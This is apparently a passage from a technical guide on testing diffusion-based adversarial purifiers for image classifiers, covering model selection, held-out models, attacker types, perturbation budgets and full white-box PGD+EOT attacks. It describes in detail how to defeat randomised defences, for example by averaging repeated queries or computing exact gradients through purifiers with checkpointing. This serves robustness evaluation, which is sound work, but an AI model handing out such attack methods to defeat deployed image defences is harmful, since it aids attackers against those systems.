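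Zhou and colleagues tested one purifier on three ResNet-18 networks that differed in their adversarial training, which covers the training-recipe half of this design. Under the most damaging attack, robust accuracy behind the purifier ranged from 19.29% to 31.54%, a difference of about 12 points within a single architecture.

Most of this spread was already there without the purifier, when the same classifiers ranged from 21.97% to 34.28% under that attack. In a variant, Zhou and colleagues updated the training classifier along with the purifier, then discarded the classifier and moved the purifier as before. Robust accuracy against PGD rose slightly, to 43.89%, 42.82% and 48.29%, about the same as with no purifier.

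### Keeping some models back

Developers often tune a purifier by repeatedly checking its results on classifiers and changing its settings, and every classifier used in this way counts as exposed. The tester should therefore hold out some models until the purifier's weights, noise level, sampler, number of steps and input resolution are final.

A held-out model needs to differ enough from the models used in development. A WRN-70-16 is an easy test for a purifier tuned with a WRN-28-10, and a classifier built on the same pretrained weights as the training classifier may be even easier. To claim that the purifier protects new families, the developer should hold out whole families. If the purifier contains or is guided by a pretrained network, that network and its close relatives also count as models used in development.

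Both models in a matched pair should be development models, or both should be held out. If the developer used ConvNeXt to choose the noise level and saw Swin only at the end, a gap between their results could come from Swin's attention or from tuning the purifier on ConvNeXt. If the developer adjusts the purifier after a held-out model does badly, that model becomes a development model, and the next test needs a new held-out model.

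Published papers do not always keep to this separation. In *DBLP*'s CIFAR-10 experiments, the purifier had access to the classifier it protected, as the paper acknowledges when comparing the purifier with adversarial training. Such a result can support a claim about that classifier only. The models used to build transfer attacks also need to be chosen separately, because *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks on one purifier can also work against others.

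### A selection procedure

A tester can put these requirements together in the following order.

1. Write down the population that the claim covers, including the dataset, the input size, the lowest acceptable clean accuracy and the families of model.
2. List every classifier that shaped the purifier, whether through gradients, attacked training images or the choice of settings. Keep one of them in the test as a reference and label it as exposed.
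3. For each family in the claim, choose a widely used model with public weights before running any attack, so that nobody can pick the models that turn out well.
4. Add at least one pair that isolates architecture and one that isolates the training recipe.
5. Run each classifier without the purifier and check that it reproduces its published clean accuracy. This catches errors in resizing and normalisation, and does no harm to held-out models because the purifier isn't involved.
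6. Fix the purifier and all its settings, then run the held-out models and report every result, including failures.

For an ImageNet purifier tuned with the older ResNet-50, a modest selection might have seven models. The tester would use the two ResNet-50 versions for development, one as the exposed reference and the other as its recipe pair, and hold out the small ConvNeXt and Swin, MobileNetV2, a plain transformer such as DeiT-S and one CLIP transformer until the end. The recipe pair is a weak comparison because only one of its members supplied gradients to the purifier, so a careful tester would add two versions of another architecture to the held-out group. The number of models needed depends on how far the tester wants to generalise beyond them.

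If the budget doesn't cover full attacks on all seven models, it is better to drop a family and make a narrower claim from strong attacks on, say, four models. Weak attacks on all seven would mostly measure clean accuracy.

### The choices in published tests

In 2022, Nie and colleagues chose one of the more varied sets of models. On ImageNet, they put DiffPure in front of a ResNet-50, a WideResNet-50-2 (the same depth with wider layers) and DeiT-S, a plain transformer about the size of the ResNet-50. The adversarial perturbations were limited to 4/255 in the maximum norm. The last row of the table gives the best adversarially trained model of each architecture in their comparison.

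| | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy with DiffPure | 67.79% | 71.16% | 73.63% |
| Robust accuracy with DiffPure | 40.93% | 44.39% | 43.18% |
| Robust accuracy with adversarial training | 37.89% | 39.25% | 35.50% |

Nie and colleagues observe that DiffPure's advantage over adversarial training was largest on the transformer, at 7.68 points, mainly because the adversarially trained transformer was the weakest of the three baselines. DiffPure's robust accuracy was no better on the transformer than on the WideResNet. The transformer had the highest clean accuracy but kept the smallest share of it under attack, about 59%. These differences are small compared with the reported uncertainty of one to two points on each robust figure. The two convolutional networks are also close in size, but DeiT models normally get much heavier augmentation than a standard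 ResNet-50, so comparing those two changes both the training recipe and the architecture.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack, which was too weak. *AMRM-Pure* cites several later studies that found it overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) re-examined how researchers tested these purifiers and recommended a more reliable method. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy with a WRN-28-10 was 70.64% in the original paper and 42.4% under the stronger attack used by Li and colleagues. For ImageNet, *AMRM-Pure* reports 30.15% for DiffPure with a ResNet-101 at the same 4/255 budget. The original numbers don't show whether a stronger attack would reduce accuracy equally for all three architectures, so even their order is uncertain.

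*Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) tested a purifier called IMPure with three ImageNet classifiers, Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-v2-101. IMPure hides part of the information in each patch of an image and reconstructs it from the other patches. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, which is larger than most, the classifiers' accuracy against PGD was 75.00%, 76.44% and 75.70% respectively. Against the most damaging of the nine attacks tested, it was 58.52%, 60.74% and 57.52%.

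The three models are less independent than these similar figures suggest. All are convolutional, and two belong to the Inception line. Liu, Lian and colleagues compared features from VGG-19, another convolutional network, when training the purifier, to avoid fitting it to one target. But they say they made the training images by running the same nine attacks on pictures that the target models classified correctly. The protected models therefore appear to have influenced the purifier's training, and none was held out. The paper doesn't make clear whether they used one set of purifier weights for all three models.

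The design has two further problems. For each classifier, Liu, Lian and colleagues kept only the test pictures it classified correctly and resized them to fit its input. Every classifier therefore starts at 100% clean accuracy, but on different pictures and possibly at different resolutions. They also generated the attacks without taking the purifier into account. The experiment shows that IMPure can repair many attacked images for three convolutional networks, but it doesn't test how well the purifier works on unfamiliar architectures.

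*AMRM-Pure* (AISTATS 2026) used a stronger attack on the purifier and classifier together, with 200 PGD steps and 20 random purifier runs per gradient estimate. The paper tuned two purifiers with a WRN-28-10 and moved them to two other classifiers, one based on a masked autoencoder (MAE), which reconstructs hidden patches, and the other on MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also learns from masked images. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 in the maximum norm and 1 in the Euclidean norm.

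| Purifier | WRN-70-16, maximum norm | WRN-70-16, Euclidean | ResNet-50, maximum norm | ResNet-50, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 42.20% | 60.80% | 38.02% | 54.74% |
| Tuned MAE version | 44.27% | 62.42% | 43.72% | 60.08% |
| Tuned MaskDiT version | 58.37% | 68.55% | 54.22% | 67.15% |

The MaskDiT version scored 62.13% in the maximum norm with its training classifier, then lost 3.8 points on the larger WideResNet and 7.9 on the ResNet-50. The MAE version scored only 45.15% with its training classifier and lost at most 1.4 points on the others. The MaskDiT version was still better with every classifier, but it lost a larger share of its performance on the new ones.

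The ResNet-50 may be harder to protect. The MaskDiT version did 4.15 points worse with it than with the WRN-70-16 in the maximum norm, and DiffPure, which nobody had tuned with a WideResNet, did 4.18 points worse. These similar drops suggest that specialisation to WideResNets isn't the main cause. The paper gives no clean accuracies for the transfer test, so readers can't tell whether the ResNet-50 was less accurate to begin with. It also omits the untuned MaskDiT purifier's result with the ResNet-50, which would show how much the shared tuning helped there.

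The 5.6-point retraining gap for the WRN-70-16 depends on the assumption that the purifier behind the separate 63.94% figure was trained with that network as its classifier. This is more likely, because otherwise the paper reports two different results, 58.37% and 63.94%, for the same purifier and classifier under the same budget. Under the same assumption, the retraining gap in the Euclidean norm is 7.0 points, from 75.50% to 68.55%.

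Even this reading needs confirmation from the authors, because some of the paper's labels seem to be wrong. Two more tables give 73.57% and 69.57% for the tuned MaskDiT purifier with the WRN-70-16 in the Euclidean norm. The first number exactly matches the WRN-28-10 result elsewhere in the paper. In the second table, the results for the other three versions of the purifier also exactly match those for WRN-28-10. Somebody probably copied results for the smaller network into tables labelled with the larger one. A transfer test depends on knowing which classifier produced each number, so such labelling errors can undermine it even when the attacks are sound.

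### Simple defences on mobile networks

None of these tests included a mobile network. Mukta and colleagues addressed that gap in September 2026, but they used simple image processing instead of trained purifiers. They compared ResNet-50 with two depthwise-separable networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, using public ImageNet weights and 500 pictures that all three classified correctly. They attacked each classifier with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which in a single step changes every colour value by the same amount ε in the direction that increases the error. The attacker did not know about the defence.

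The table shows how often each defence restored the correct label at the smallest attack strength, ε = 0.001.

| Defence | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer colour levels (4-bit) | 52.23% | 16.30% | 0.20% |
| Blur followed by JPEG compression | 31.21% | 25.99% | 0.00% |
| Gaussian blur | 29.09% | 17.62% | 0.40% |
| JPEG compression | 22.08% | 18.28% | 0.60% |
| Median filter | 22.08% | 13.22% | 0.00% |
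| Shrinking and enlarging | 15.71% | 5.51% | 0.40% |

The best defence for ResNet-50 was among the poorer ones for MobileNetV2, and no defence worked for EfficientNet-B0. MobileNetV2's recovery rate stayed below 9% at all higher attack strengths. Mukta and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture. They suggest that filtering each channel separately makes the attack's gradients more concentrated and harder to disrupt, but they have not tested this. To support an architectural cause, they note that EfficientNet-B0 did worse than MobileNetV2 despite having more parameters. This is evidence against size as the explanation, but not against differences in training or input format.

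The percentages are also recovery rates among successful attacks, not robust accuracies in the usual sense. For ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, they match whole numbers of pictures only if the denominator is the number of pictures on which the attack succeeded: 52.23% is 246 of 471, and 25.99% is 118 of 454. The two networks' 95% confidence intervals overlap for JPEG compression and for blur followed by JPEG, so the evidence that ResNet-50 does better comes from the other four defences.

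The result for EfficientNet-B0 looks like a fault in the experiment. At ε = 0.001, on the scale from −1 to 1 that Mukta and colleagues used, the attack changes each value by about an eighth of one colour level. A median filter, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood, should make the attacked and clean pictures almost identical. Yet EfficientNet-B0 classified 55.2% of the filtered clean pictures correctly and none of the filtered attacked ones. The paper also reports the same image distortion for this network at every attack strength, equivalent to a typical change of about 150 colour levels. It attributes this to the network's internal scaling and excludes those distortion figures from its analysis of image quality. But if the attacked pictures reached the network on the wrong scale, filtering could not have corrected them, and the recovery rates would be meaningless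 too.

The results for the other two networks also show signs of problems. At the largest strength, ε = 0.1, the reported distortion implies a typical change of about 25 colour levels for ResNet-50 but only 12 for MobileNetV2, so the same nominal budget was about twice as large for ResNet-50. At ε = 0.001 the distortions were equal, so this mismatch doesn't explain the differences in the table. Attacks transferred between ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 succeeded 100% of the time at every strength, while direct attacks at the smallest strength succeeded 94.2% and 90.8% of the time. This is more worrying, because an attack usually becomes weaker when moved to a different model. An error in converting images between the two networks' input formats could produce this pattern.

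Mukta and colleagues acknowledge that three architectures cannot represent all convolutional networks, and that they tested only FGSM, with an attacker who didn't know about the defences. They propose extending the work to newer mobile networks, hybrids such as MobileViT, stronger attacks and diffusion purifiers. Their experiment is a good reason to include mobile networks in a cross-model test, but it gives little evidence on whether a trained purifier would fail on them. A tester could settle that question more directly by taking a ResNet, replacing its ordinary convolutions with depthwise-separable ones, training both versions with the same recipe to similar clean accuracy, and attacking each behind the same purifier.

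## Choosing the attackers and the perturbation budgets

A tester has to decide what the attackers know and how much they may change each image. These decisions can affect the result more than the choice of purifier does. Li and colleagues measured 42.2% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a WRN-70-16 under a full white-box attack. Against attackers who could not see inside the purifier, the same pair kept about 90% at the same perturbation budget.

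### Four kinds of attacker

| Attacker | What the attacker uses | Matching deployment | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-only | The classifier's weights, with no knowledge of the purifier | A public classifier behind a secret purifier | The purifier removes perturbations that weren't designed to survive it |
| Transfer | A different model or defended pair | A closed system that gives the attacker no feedback | Perturbations from that source don't carry over |
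| Query | The defended pair's answers to submitted images | An online service that returns scores or labels | That search method fails within that number of queries |
| Full white-box | The weights and gradients of both purifier and classifier | Published weights, or software on the attacker's own device | The strongest gradient attack the tester could build fails, even without secrecy |

The order is approximate, because a query attacker may know nothing about the classifier's weights but can observe how the defended pair behaves. A full white-box attacker can do everything the other three can. If one of those three lowers robust accuracy more than the tester's white-box attack does, the white-box attack is too weak.

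*Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models* (Blau, Ganz and colleagues, 2022) points out that a classifier-only attack is necessarily suboptimal, because it optimises the perturbation for the classifier alone, f(x), instead of the purifier and classifier together, f(g(x)). *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, a network trained to move attacked CIFAR-10 images back towards the clean originals without adding any noise. In front of a WideResNet, this purifier had 92.23% robust accuracy against a classifier-only PGD attack and 1.17% against a full white-box attack. DiffPure had 85.69% and 38.88%, so switching to the white-box attack reversed the ranking of the two purifiers.

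Collaert and colleagues argue that researchers should pay more attention to attackers who don't know about the purifier. Many organisations deploy classifiers with public weights, and an attacker may study the classifier without suspecting that a purifier is in use. This is true of some deployments, but the protection lasts only until somebody discovers the purifier. The main attraction of a cross-model defence is that many organisations can share one purifier, but a shared purifier would be especially hard to keep secret.

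The threat model should also specify how many tries the attacker gets, because a randomised purifier may fail on the second try after succeeding on the first. Collaert and colleagues submitted each attacked image ten times and counted the attack as successful if the classifier was wrong even once. Under this rule, DiffPure's robust accuracy against the white-box attack fell from 38.88% to 15.56%. Its accuracy on clean images also fell, from 88.70% to 70.55%, so some of the loss under attack comes from random errors that occur even without an attack.

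### The same purifier under five attacks

Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how much the choice of attacker can change the numbers. The last column of the table gives results for a WRN-70-16 with adversarial training and no purifier, the strongest of the four they compared.

| Attack at 8/255 | DiffPure | ADBM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.51% | 91.86% | 93.25% |
| RayS (query) | 90.92% | 91.31% | 81.89% |
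| Square (query) | 90.53% | 91.50% | 76.30% |
| SPSA (query) | 90.33% | 90.72% | 82.13% |
| Transfer | 90.16% | 90.39% | 90.34% |
| Full white-box | 42.2% | 47.7% | 70.72% |

DiffPure did 14 points better than adversarial training against the Square attack but 28 points worse against the full white-box attack. A company that offers its classifier only through an online service might reasonably prefer DiffPure, while one that ships the whole system to customers should prefer adversarial training.

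The transfer attack in the table is really a classifier-only attack, since Li and colleagues computed it on the unprotected classifier. It doesn't test perturbations built against a different defended pair. The averages they report for the four black-box attacks also include clean accuracy. Leaving it out lowers DiffPure's average from 90.89% to 90.49% and the adversarially trained model's from 84.78% to 82.67%.

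### How query attacks search

A score-based attacker sees the classifier's confidence in each class, while a label-only attacker sees only the predicted class. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) note in *Random Logit Scaling* that strong score-based attacks can succeed within dozens of queries, but label-only attacks need thousands.

Square is a score-based attack that doesn't use gradients. The attacker tracks the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. When the margin drops below zero, the classifier is wrong. At each step, the attacker picks a square region at random, shifts its colours up or down by the full budget, and submits the new image. The attacker keeps the change if it reduces the margin and discards it otherwise. The squares shrink as the search continues.

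RayS needs only the model's predicted labels. It starts with a direction that moves every colour value up or down by the same amount, and finds the smallest distance along it at which the label changes. It then swaps up and down within one block of the image and checks whether the new direction also changes the label at that distance. If so, it keeps the new direction and uses binary search to find a shorter distance. It repeats this with other blocks, which get smaller over time, and succeeds once the distance is within the budget.

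Both searches depend on comparing answers, and a randomised purifier makes those answers noisy. Suppose a new square lowers the average margin by 0.01, but the margin has a standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs on the same image. A single comparison is then right only about 56% of the time. A lucky run can also set a record low margin that later, better images fail to beat. In RayS, one accidental misclassification can make the boundary seem closer than it is.

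The attacker can respond by submitting each image many times and averaging the scores. With 100 runs per image in this example, the attacker would decide correctly about 92% of the time, but would need 100 times as many queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) criticises randomised defences in general because a determined attacker can average the noise away or use more queries.

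Li and colleagues allowed Square and RayS 5,000 search steps each and don't mention averaging over repeated runs. Their third query attack, SPSA, estimates a gradient from the effect of random changes of about a quarter of a colour level each. The noise DiffPure adds at the start is typically around 40 levels, so it easily hides the effect of such small changes. The 90% figures are therefore good evidence of protection against an attacker who has a few thousand queries and treats the system as deterministic. An attacker who averaged 20 runs at each of 5,000 steps would need 100,000 queries, and a service that doesn't limit queries should test against such an attack.

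### Query attackers who adapt

In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested how much query attackers gain by adapting to a defence. They ran the Square attack with 2,500 queries and a maximum-norm budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) on three ImageNet classifiers, including MaxViT-T, which combines convolution and attention. For each classifier, they used 1,000 images that it labelled correctly without a defence.

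One defence added random noise to the input, as a diffusion purifier does in its first stage, but did not denoise it afterwards. Another, AAA-linear, altered the reported scores so that, over short intervals, the margin appeared to rise when it was falling. The adapted versions of the Square attack sometimes accepted images whose scores looked worse, or switched between seeking lower and higher margins.

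| Defence and attack | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard Square | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Random noise, standard Square | 53.3% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
| Random noise, most damaging version | 53.1% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
| AAA-linear, standard Square | 73.4% | 79.9% | 91.9% |
| AAA-linear, direction-switching Square | 22.2% | 17.5% | 40.6% |

AAA-linear lost more than 50 points on every model when the attack switched direction. None of the adapted attacks did better against random noise, but none of them averaged repeated queries, the obvious response to randomness. Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging against several randomised defences and found that their own, which randomly rescales the scores, held up best and made attacks take considerably more effort. They acknowledge that it can't stop label-only attacks, because it never changes the predicted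 label. A purifier changes the image, so it may hinder both score-based and label-only attacks, and a tester should use one of each, with averaging.

### Why every attacker must face every model

The results for AAA-linear also show why a tester needs to run the same attackers on every model. With this defence, RegNet-Y was 6.5 points more robust than WideResNet-50 against standard Square but 4.7 points less robust against direction-switching Square.

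A claim that a purifier protects four models against two attackers is really eight separate claims. Li and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 query attacks only with a WRN-70-16. When they moved the ADBM purifier to a vision transformer, they used only the full white-box attack. These two experiments don't show that the transformer would also keep 90% accuracy against Square. It might, but its scores could also vary less between runs, which would make the attack's search easier.

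Averages can hide a weak result against one attacker as easily as a weak result on one model. Blau and colleagues average robust accuracy over four budgets on CIFAR-10, and an average of 50% could mean 50% under every budget, or 90% under two and 10% under the other two.

### Customary budgets

Most purifier papers use a small set of standard budgets, which makes their results easier to compare.

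| Dataset | Image size | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 8/255 | 0.5 or 1, sometimes 2 | 12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 4/255 | 1 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 4/255 | 2 | 75 |

The Euclidean sizes differ partly because larger images have more values to change. Shifting all n colour values by an amount s produces a Euclidean change of s√n. A full 8/255 shift has a Euclidean size of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, where n is 3,072, and a 4/255 shift has a size of 6.1 on ImageNet, where n is 150,528. If the change is spread evenly, a Euclidean budget of 2 on ImageNet allows a shift of 1.3 colour levels per value, while a budget of 1 on CIFAR-10 allows 4.6, so the ImageNet budget is tighter per value even though it is the larger number.

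Researchers also choose budgets for different purposes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard dominated by adversarially trained classifiers, uses a Euclidean budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, so researchers who want to compare their results with those classifiers use 0.5 too. Blau and colleagues tested Euclidean budgets of 1 and 2 and maximum-norm budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 to see how defences behave beyond the attacks used in training. Robust accuracies measured at Euclidean budgets of 0.5 and 1 aren't comparable, even on the same dataset.

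Scaling mistakes can change the perturbation budget by another factor of two. Many diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so a Euclidean change of 1 on that scale is only 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

### Drawing a curve for each model

Robust accuracy at a single budget is not enough to compare models reliably. Each image has a smallest perturbation that makes the classifier fail, and robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of images for which that perturbation is larger than the budget. (A randomised purifier blurs this threshold, because the same perturbation may work only some of the time.) Two models can therefore have the same robust accuracy at 8/255 even if most of one model's failures need almost the whole budget and most of the other's need only a quarter of it.

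To plot accuracy against perturbation budget, the tester measures clean accuracy behind the purifier for the point at zero, then runs a new attack at each larger budget, such as 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The tester keeps the images and purifier settings the same and increases the attacker's step size with the budget. Accuracy should never rise with the budget by more than sampling error, because an attacker with a larger budget could always use the smaller perturbation. At 128/255 the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the attack is faulty if accuracy stays above the level of guessing.

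Two models' curves of accuracy against perturbation budget can cross. Suppose a transformer behind the purifier has 91% clean accuracy, then 78% robust accuracy at 2/255, 61% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A convolutional network has 85% clean accuracy, then 73%, 61% and 42% at the same budgets. A tester who used only 2/255 would conclude that the purifier protects the transformer better, but would conclude the opposite using only 8/255. This happens when one model classifies more clean images correctly, but many of them only by a small margin.

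In Nie and colleagues' ImageNet results, DeiT-S was more accurate than the WideResNet on clean images but slightly less accurate at a perturbation budget of 4/255, so the two models' accuracy curves may cross. Only full curves under a stronger attack could confirm this.

### Threats outside the purifier's training

Developers often say that purifiers can handle attacks not seen in training, and there is good evidence of this for attacks in other norms. Li and colleagues trained ADBM only on maximum-norm perturbations, and its robust accuracy with the WRN-70-16 was 47.7% in that norm, 49.6% in the L1 norm and 63.3% in the Euclidean norm. The robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network in their comparison fell from 70.72% in the maximum norm to 8.48% in the L1 norm and 28.98% in the Euclidean norm.

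Attackers can also blur an image, distort it or cover part of it. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested such changes on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet. The patch attack replaced a 7 by 7 square in the centre of the image. The blur attack averaged each pixel with its neighbours in a 5 by 5 window, using weights the attacker could adjust within limits. The distortion attack moved pixels by up to three positions, with smoothing to keep the image looking natural.

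The NAPPure purifier searches for a clean image and a set of perturbation parameters that together reproduce the attacked image. One version requires the attack type in advance, while the other, NAPPure-joint, allows for all four types at once.

| Attack | No defence | DiffPure | NAPPure, type known | NAPPure, type unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise, 8/255 | 0.00% | 79.10% | 82.81% | 76.56% |
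| Patch | 10.74% | 69.73% | 76.75% | 76.37% |
| Blur | 9.57% | 59.38% | 66.40% | 60.54% |
| Distortion | 0.00% | 23.06% | 48.24% | 25.39% |

DiffPure lost 56 points when the attacker bent the image instead of adding noise. The noise DiffPure adds can mask a small added pattern, but a slightly bent picture still looks like a natural photograph, so the denoiser is unlikely to straighten it. NAPPure's average over the four attacks was 10.7 points higher than DiffPure's when it was given the attack type, but only 1.9 points higher when it wasn't. Most of the improvement therefore depended on information that a real system wouldn't have. But on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, the version without that information beat DiffPure by 11.7 points.

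The high figures in this table are probably overestimates. Nan and colleagues report 79.10% for DiffPure at 8/255, where Li and colleagues measured 42.2%. Nan's team used a newer diffusion model, but they also used a variant of PGD from AutoAttack, which overestimated DiffPure's robustness in earlier tests. A stronger attack could lower any of these numbers, so 23.06% against distortion is strong evidence of a weakness, but 69.73% against patches is only weak evidence of protection. The experiments used one classifier per dataset, so they can't show whether the weakness is equally severe for other architectures.

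Some unfamiliar attacks greatly reduce accuracy even when the attacker ignores the purifier. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Li and colleagues placed DiffPure in front of a ResNet-50, which then had 77.3% clean accuracy. An attack that recolours the picture reduced this to 30.1%, and one that spreads noise in patches reduced it to 38.4%. With ADBM as the purifier, accuracy under both attacks was about four points higher. The 90% results on CIFAR-10 alone could therefore mislead a tester into thinking that attackers without access to the purifier are harmless.

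Frequency-limited attacks are particularly relevant to claims that one purifier protects many models. High frequencies in an image are fine detail, and low frequencies are broad changes in brightness and colour. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) lets an attacker alter the strength or position of an image's frequency components, its pixels, or all of these. The changes were mostly high-frequency for a ResNet-50 but in the middle and low frequencies for ViT-B and Swin-B, so one purifier may have to remove different kinds of damage for different models.

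After purification with DiffPure, accuracy on the attacked images was at least 64% for the ResNet-50, 74% for ViT-B and 77% for Swin-B, close to the accuracy of about 70%, 76% and 79% on purified clean images. But Amerehi and Healy computed the attacks on the classifiers without the purifier. They also penalised large changes instead of setting a fixed budget, so the perturbations may have differed in size between models. An attacker who included the purifier could look for frequencies that survive it, and those may differ between a ResNet and a transformer.

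### A minimum grid

The following grid is for claims that assume the attacker has full knowledge. Every attack listed in a row has to be run on every model in the test.

| Claim | Attackers | Budgets for the full white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Listed models | Classifier-only and full white-box | Zero, half the stated budget, the stated budget and twice that |
| Same family | The same, plus score-based and label-only query attacks with averaging | The same |
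| New families | The same, plus a transfer attack from a defended pair in another family | The same, plus the customary budget in a second norm |
| Any classifier | No set of attacks is enough without a proof, but the attacks for new families can find counterexamples | The same as for new families |

The query attacks matter more as the models become more varied, because a gradient attack tuned on one network may work badly on another. The test includes a second norm because architectures may tolerate different kinds of perturbation.

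If the claim covers only a weaker attacker, such as a customer of an online service, the tester should draw the curve with the strongest attack that attacker could carry out. If the claim includes protection against unfamiliar threats, the tester should add patch, blur, distortion and frequency-limited attacks, each at two sizes and computed through the purifier.

Testing a claim about new families at 4/255 on seven ImageNet models requires eight runs per model, or 56 in total: full white-box attacks at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, one in the Euclidean norm, and four other attacks. The classifier-only attacks should come first because they need the least compute, and the claim is already refuted if any model falls below the promised level under them. The tester should then run the white-box attack at the stated budget on all seven models before running the rest of the curves.

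## Attacking each purifier and classifier together

A full white-box attack treats the purifier g and the protected model f as one function, f(g(x)), and follows its gradient to find a perturbation that causes a wrong answer. With a diffusion purifier, this gradient takes a lot of memory to compute and changes from run to run. Researchers first used shortcuts around these two problems, which explains much of the measured robustness that later tests did not confirm.

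### The attack step by step

Let g(x; z) be the purifier's output for image x, where z is all the random noise the purifier draws in one run. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises the average loss over z without changing any colour value by more than the budget ε. The usual method, PGD+EOT, combines projected gradient descent with expectation over transformation.

1. Start with δ at zero, or at a random point within the budget.
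2. Purify x + δ N times with fresh noise z₁, …, z_N, and classify each result.
3. For each run, compute the loss and trace its gradient back to the input, through the classifier, every denoising step and the initial addition of noise.
4. Average the N gradients: G = (1/N) · Σ ∇L(f(g(x + δ; zᵢ)), y).
5. Update the perturbation: δ ← Π(δ + η · sign(G)).
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 K times, then test the final image on new purifier runs.

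In the update, sign(G) is +1 or −1 for each colour value, so every value moves by the step size η in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then cuts any change larger than ε back to ε and keeps all colours between 0 and 1. For a Euclidean budget, the attacker usually divides G by its length instead of taking signs, and Π shrinks δ if its length exceeds the budget.

Li and colleagues used K = 200, N = 20 and η = 0.007 for a budget of 8/255. Each step moves a colour value by slightly less than two levels, so the attack can reach the edge of the budget in five steps and use the remaining steps to refine the pattern.

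Step 3 is the hard part. If x_t is the partly denoised image with t steps left, the chain rule gives ∂L/∂x_t = ∂L/∂x_{t−1} · ∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t. The attacker applies this once per denoising step, each time going through the whole denoising network. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) points out that hundreds of denoising steps make the computation thousands of layers deep, so gradients can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

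Step 4 handles the randomness by averaging N runs, which divides the random error by the square root of N. Using 20 runs therefore reduces the error by a factor of about 4.5, and halving it again takes 80 runs.

### Getting the gradient through the purifier

Software normally stores every intermediate result of the forward computation to compute a gradient. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes of graphics memory, but the original DiffPure uses 100. Researchers have tried several ways to get around this limit.

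| Method | How it works | Exact gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct backpropagation | Stores every intermediate result | Yes, but only short purifiers fit in memory |
| Identity approximation (BPDA) | Runs the purifier forwards, then treats it as if it had returned its input unchanged | No |
| Adjoint method | Solves a second differential equation to trace the gradient back | In theory, but numerical errors spoil it |
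| Shortened surrogate | Removes the same noise in fewer, larger steps and uses the gradient of that shorter process | No |
| Gradient checkpointing | Stores only the image and noise at each step, and recomputes the rest when needed | Yes, up to rounding |

BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) takes little compute, but it doesn't account for how the purifier responds to the perturbation. Lee and Kim tested three versions of a guided diffusion purifier, which steers the denoising to keep the output similar to the input. Under BPDA, the versions had similar robust accuracies of 75.23% without guidance, 75.59% with one similarity measure and 74.02% with another. When the attack used gradients from a shortened surrogate, the figures were 38.44%, 24.06% and 6.88%, which showed that guidance had made the purifier much weaker and that BPDA had failed to detect this.

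Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method in the original DiffPure tests. Lee and Kim compared the adjoint gradient with the exact gradient on a deterministic version of DiffPure, using only ten denoising steps so that direct backpropagation fitted in memory. Robust accuracy was 70.47% with the adjoint gradient and 35.96% with the exact one. The purifier and the attack were otherwise the same, so the adjoint method's poor gradient accounts for the whole difference of 34.5 points.

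A surrogate can work well if it isn't too coarse. Against the 100-step random DiffPure, Lee and Kim measured 46.84% robust accuracy with a 20-step surrogate, 50.12% with 10 steps and 62.93% with 4. The best surrogate is also hard to predict. For their own purifier, which cleans each image eight times, they tried six surrogates, measured robust accuracy between 55.82% and 62.73%, and reported the lowest.

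Checkpointing makes it practical to compute the full gradient instead of approximating it. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) save the image and the random noise at every denoising step during the forward pass. During the backward pass, they reload and recompute one step at a time, take its gradient and discard the intermediate results. Memory use hardly grows with the number of steps, but computing time roughly doubles. In their memory test, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps, while checkpointing handled 1,500. The checkpointed gradients matched directly computed ones to within about one part in a million.

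That last check is worth copying, because checkpointing code can be wrong without crashing. For example, if the code draws new noise when it recomputes a step, the result is no longer the gradient of the run that produced the loss. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report finding and fixing problems in all the earlier checkpointing implementations they examined.

### How DiffPure's measured robustness fell

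Li and colleagues collected results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under successively better attacks, all with a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm.

| Attack | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Identity approximation | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues (2022) | Adjoint method | 71.29% |
| Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) | Checkpointing, with too few steps or purifier runs | 53.52% |
| Lee and Kim (2023) | Shortened surrogate | 51.13% |
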